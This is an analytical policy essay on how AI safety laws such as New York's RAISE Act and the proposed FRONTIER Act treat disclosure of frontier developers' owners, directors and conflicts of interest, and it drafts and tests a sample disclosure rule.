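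## What do AI laws ask about leaders, and what could be added?

AI safety laws mostly regulate how a developer manages risk and contain very little about the people who run it. The closest thing to a disclosure rule about people is a section of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The section covers owners rather than directors or executives.

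### New York's ownership statement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act's heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's ownership rule is in section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. It files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

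In the statement, a private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more, probably because publicly traded companies already report their large shareholders to the SEC.

OpenAI, which is private, would presumably have to list the OpenAI Foundation and its largest investors, such as Microsoft. It would not have to list its president, Greg Brockman, whose stake is only about 3.5 percent, or Sam Altman, who owns no shares directly.

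Who a listed developer must name depends largely on what the office counts as an "interest". Founder LLC, the voting company of Anthropic's founders, has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no share in Anthropic's value. Anthropic would have to name it if votes count, and might have nobody to name if only economic value does. The same question arises at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes but far less than half of the shares.

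Developers do not have to name their directors or executives. Apart from owners, they must name only three contacts who answer official inquiries, so officials may not know who approved a model's release.

The office could ask for more, because it designs the form and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Section 1429 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets it consider further reporting or publication duties that would help safety and transparency. Read broadly, these powers would allow a question about directors' stakes in suppliers. A developer could object that legislators had listed the items they wanted, and that the examples in section 1429 concern incidents and safety protocols rather than finances. New York's highest court accepted a similar objection in 2014, when it struck down New York City's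 limit on large sugary drinks because the health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. A form limited to directors' names and posts would be easier to defend.

The public might not see the ownership statements. The Act requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but does not clearly require it to publish what they filed. The office can probably publish the owners too, because the Act forbids it to include the contacts' details, and that rule would be unnecessary if the list could contain only company names. A reporter could also request a statement under the state's freedom of information law. The Act exempts safety incident reports from that law but not ownership statements, although the law's general exceptions for privacy and trade secrets might still apply.

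A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or anything else important in the statement changes. After a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a missing statement or uncorrected false information. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These larger penalties also apply to a developer that fails to file, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

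### Processes and persons

The other main AI laws and agreements require even less disclosure about who runs a developer. The table lists their requirements about processes separately from those about people.

| Law or agreement | Status in early December 2026 | Processes | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework that covers internal governance | Large owners and three contacts |
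| California's SB 53 | In force | A similar framework, and an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns | Officers and directors must receive those concerns, but disclose nothing about themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A similar framework, and a yearly outside audit | Independence checks on the leaders of outside verifiers; none on developers' leaders in the framework duties |
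| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Open challenge to risk decisions, and independent, properly funded risk staff | Who is responsible for managing and checking risk, but not what they own |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty to disclose anything |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes Illinois's SB 315 as a frontier model safety bill too. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would move such duties from Illinois, California and New York to the federal government.

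RAISE and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer to describe its "internal governance practices", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that California's law uses the same language as New York's. But the sections on safety frameworks in RAISE and the FRONTIER Act don't require the developer to name anyone in its framework, so a company could probably comply by describing a safety committee without saying who sits on it.

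These laws may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaches its own framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. Suppose one developer's framework says that its head of safety can veto a release, and another's says that senior leaders will review the risks. If the chief executive overrules the head of safety, the first developer may owe a fine for doing something the second can do freely. Requiring developers to name the person with the final say would remove the advantage of being vague.

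SB 53 involves leaders personally in one respect. A large developer must give staff who assess or manage risk an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules make it harder for directors to claim that they weren't told about a problem, but the public doesn't learn what they were told or what they did about it.

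The EU code comes closest to the British statement of responsibilities for senior bankers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that signed the code must define and document who is responsible for assessing their risk management, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

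The FRONTIER Act is stricter about the people who check developers than about the people who run them. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. The department's rules would have to cover where an IVO's money comes from, and an IVO would have to examine its own staff and leaders to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if it stopped being independent. Separately, a developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other.

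This difference is partly reasonable, because a verifier is useless if it isn't independent, whereas people expect a developer's leaders to profit from its success. But that explains only their shares in the developer, not why a verifier's leaders should disclose outside interests while a chief executive can keep a stake in a supplier private. An IVO would assess a developer's governance as well as its models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so it might ask about such stakes. But its assessment would be meant to judge catastrophic risk, so it might also decide that leaders' finances were outside its job.

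The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the least legal force. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord calls for a type of board committee that could be useful if its members were independent. Outsiders would need to know the members' interests to judge their independence, but the accord gives outsiders no right to that information.

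### What developers publish voluntarily

Most public information about who makes safety decisions comes from the developers' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. The median was 20.

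A company that copied the best governance practices from any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 75 percent. Governance had the widest gap of any area between this best-practice score and the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while ways of measuring AI risk are still being developed. If so, most developers could explain much more about who makes decisions without waiting for scientific progress.

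The frameworks described how decisions are made better than who is responsible for them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, while xAI scored 10 percent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make these decisions or challenge them. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

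These scores measure written promises, so they may not reflect how well a company is run or whether it follows its framework. They also involve judgement, and companies may have rewritten their frameworks since. More importantly for a disclosure rule, the frameworks describe posts, not the people who hold them. A company could score full marks for defining the risk officer's duties without disclosing that the officer owned shares in a supplier.

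Companies can also withdraw what they volunteer. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. From January, New York will require large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks within 30 days of making it. If Anthropic abolished the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, it would probably have to explain why.

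### Proposals for going further

The most conventional reform would extend the leadership items of Regulation S-K to large private developers. Listed companies already know how to comply, because their directors and officers routinely fill in questionnaires about their jobs, shareholdings and dealings with the company. OpenAI would need lawyers and staff to collect the answers every year, a trivial cost for a company valued at $852 billion. The main objection is that the ten percent exception would then apply to these developers too.

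The SEC could act sooner by issuing guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI, as it did for climate change in 2010 and cybersecurity in 2018. It already defines an executive officer to include people who make policy for the company, even if they work for a subsidiary. Guidance could explain when the head of an AI laboratory inside a larger group meets that definition, which might bring the leaders of xAI and Google DeepMind into their parent companies' filings. This would take the SEC little work and add a few biographies to each filing. But guidance cannot create new duties or reach a private company, and the SEC is trying to shorten its disclosure rules.

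A fit-and-proper test would go much further. New York already has some of what it would need for one. Section 1428 makes filing a condition of operating there, and the Department of Financial Services vets the leaders of cryptocurrency businesses, which must submit fingerprints, background reports and financial statements for their principal officers and large shareholders when they apply for a licence. The legislature would have to give the new office the power to reject an AI developer's leaders, because a developer now only has to file and pay.

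Vetting a couple of hundred AI leaders would be fairly cheap, but a developer might have to wait for approval before filling an urgent vacancy. The main objection is that there is no agreed standard of fitness for the job, so officials could reject a chief executive whose politics they disliked.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish a governance map and keep a register of important decisions, neither of which requires a new law. The map would show who can stop training or a release, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. Developers would also publish summaries of the register. The researchers consider an answer inadequate unless it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so.

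The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops could mean careful supervision or poor work beforehand. But a developer could raise the number of changed decisions by recording trivial changes, so an outsider would need to read at least a sample of the register.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that the first company to publish will take on some administrative work and some risk to its reputation, but won't reveal anything about its models' capabilities. The map should take little work. The register could take much more, because they want it to cover the earlier choices that lead to a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. There may be hundreds of these choices.

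A map can also be accurate but useless. For example, a committee may have the power on paper to stop a release but never dare to use it, or staff may record an objection after the decision, just to make the process look careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise both dangers and accept that the theories they draw on don't prove their measures would work. They also insist on publishing people's names rather than job titles, which could put little-known managers at risk. Naming directors and senior executives publicly, and giving less prominent people's names only to a regulator, would keep most of the benefit.

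### A sample rule

These proposals can be combined into one short rule. The version below could be a federal law, or a state could adopt most of it, although the FRONTIER Act might override some parts. States may well move first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations used to train a model, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years; applies to listed and private developers |
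| People covered | Directors, executive officers, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and anyone who can approve or stop a release |
| Control | Every holder of at least 5 percent of the shares or votes, and who can approve, stop or override a release |
| Interests | Stakes worth over $1 million in the developer or its suppliers, customers, partners and rivals, and any recusals |
| Record | Court or regulatory findings of dishonesty from the past ten years |
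| Recipient | A regulator receives the full statement and publishes a shorter version |
| Updates | Every year, with earlier notice of new deals and changes of control |
| Checking | A yearly outside audit and spot checks by the regulator |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day for the developer, and personal fines for leaders who knowingly give false answers |

The spending threshold comes from the FRONTIER Act, which also requires $50 million in revenue over three years. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sample rule leaves out the revenue test because a well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model before it had anything to sell.

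The rule has no ten percent exception. Instead, the public version would show each stake outside the developer as a share of the person's total wealth, in bands such as under 1 percent. Close relatives' stakes would count, but only the regulator would receive the relatives' names. The statement would leave out ordinary investment funds and home addresses.

The board should know about a leader's conflict of interest before it votes, but publishing the leader's stake during negotiations could reveal a secret deal. The leader would therefore report the stake to the board and the regulator before the developer signed, and the regulator would publish it within 30 days of the signing. Changes in who controls the developer would become public 21 days before they took effect, the same notice that OpenAI promised California in private.

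The audit is the part of the rule most likely to draw complaints about cost. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance, and rate governance audits lowest for cost and disruption because the methods already exist and governance arrangements change slowly. An auditor could compare leaders' statements with the developer's list of suppliers and check whether people who had recused themselves stayed out of the decision. But an auditor can't easily discover a private holding that a leader has left out, so the rule needs personal penalties for lying. The $1 million ceiling on penalties for developers matches the FRONTIER Act's. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day is too low to deter a company of this size.

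Developers would object that they already report much of this elsewhere. Under New York's rules on safety incidents, the office can let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal requirement. The sample rule could likewise accept SEC filings for any item they already cover. It leaves out political gifts because election law already covers many of them and a wider duty to disclose them would be riskier in court.

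### Testing the rule on three facts

The table compares when the public learned three facts with when the sample rule and Regulation S-K would each have revealed them if both had applied to OpenAI and Anthropic since the start of 2024.

| Fact | What actually happened | Regulation S-K | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's $1.7 billion stake in the power company Helion | Came out in court in May 2026 | His interest in the 2024 agreement, by about April 2025 | The stake, within 30 days of the 2024 agreement |
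| Altman's $3.2 million stake in the chip maker Cerebras | Came out in court in May 2026 | Probably never | Within 30 days of the January 2026 contract |
| The founder share with 50.1 percent of general votes at Anthropic | Published in the prospectus on 26 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | By 29 October 2026 |

Regulation S-K would have covered the Helion case fairly well. Altman seems to have owned about 30 percent of the company, so the ten percent exception would not have applied. OpenAI would normally have reported its 2024 dealings with insiders within four months of the end of the year. Its lawyers might have argued that an agreement about future electricity had no clear dollar value and so did not cross the $120,000 threshold. If that argument failed, investors and employees would have known about the conflict well before Altman asked OpenAI to put about $500 million into Helion. The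 sample rule would have required OpenAI to disclose the conflict sooner and to show that the stake was a large part of Altman's fortune.

The sample rule would have put Altman's Cerebras stake in a low band. This hardly matters, but it would have helped him answer critics who exaggerated the stake. The rule would have been more useful for learning about his colleagues' stakes. The campaign website claims that Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own Cerebras shares too, but outsiders have no official list to check this against. Under the rule, they could have found out whether either man had more than $1 million in the company and whether he took part in the decision.

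The sample rule would have revealed Anthropic's founder share slightly later than the prospectus did, assuming the share's voting power took effect when the company listed on 19 November. Reuters had already reported the founders' voting power in September. But Anthropic published the prospectus only because it chose to go public. A private developer that created a similar share today would not have to publish a prospectus, and New York's ownership statement might not include the share's holder. The sample rule would require the developer to announce the change three weeks in advance.

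Neither rule would have revealed that Altman asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating an investment in OpenAI. OpenAI had no part in the Helion investment, so it had no deal to report. A legislature could also require disclosure of deals between a leader's outside companies and the developer's large investors. But SoftBank and other big technology investors hold stakes in hundreds of companies, so it would have to limit the duty to investments that a leader had personally requested. An auditor would struggle to find a request made in a private conversation.
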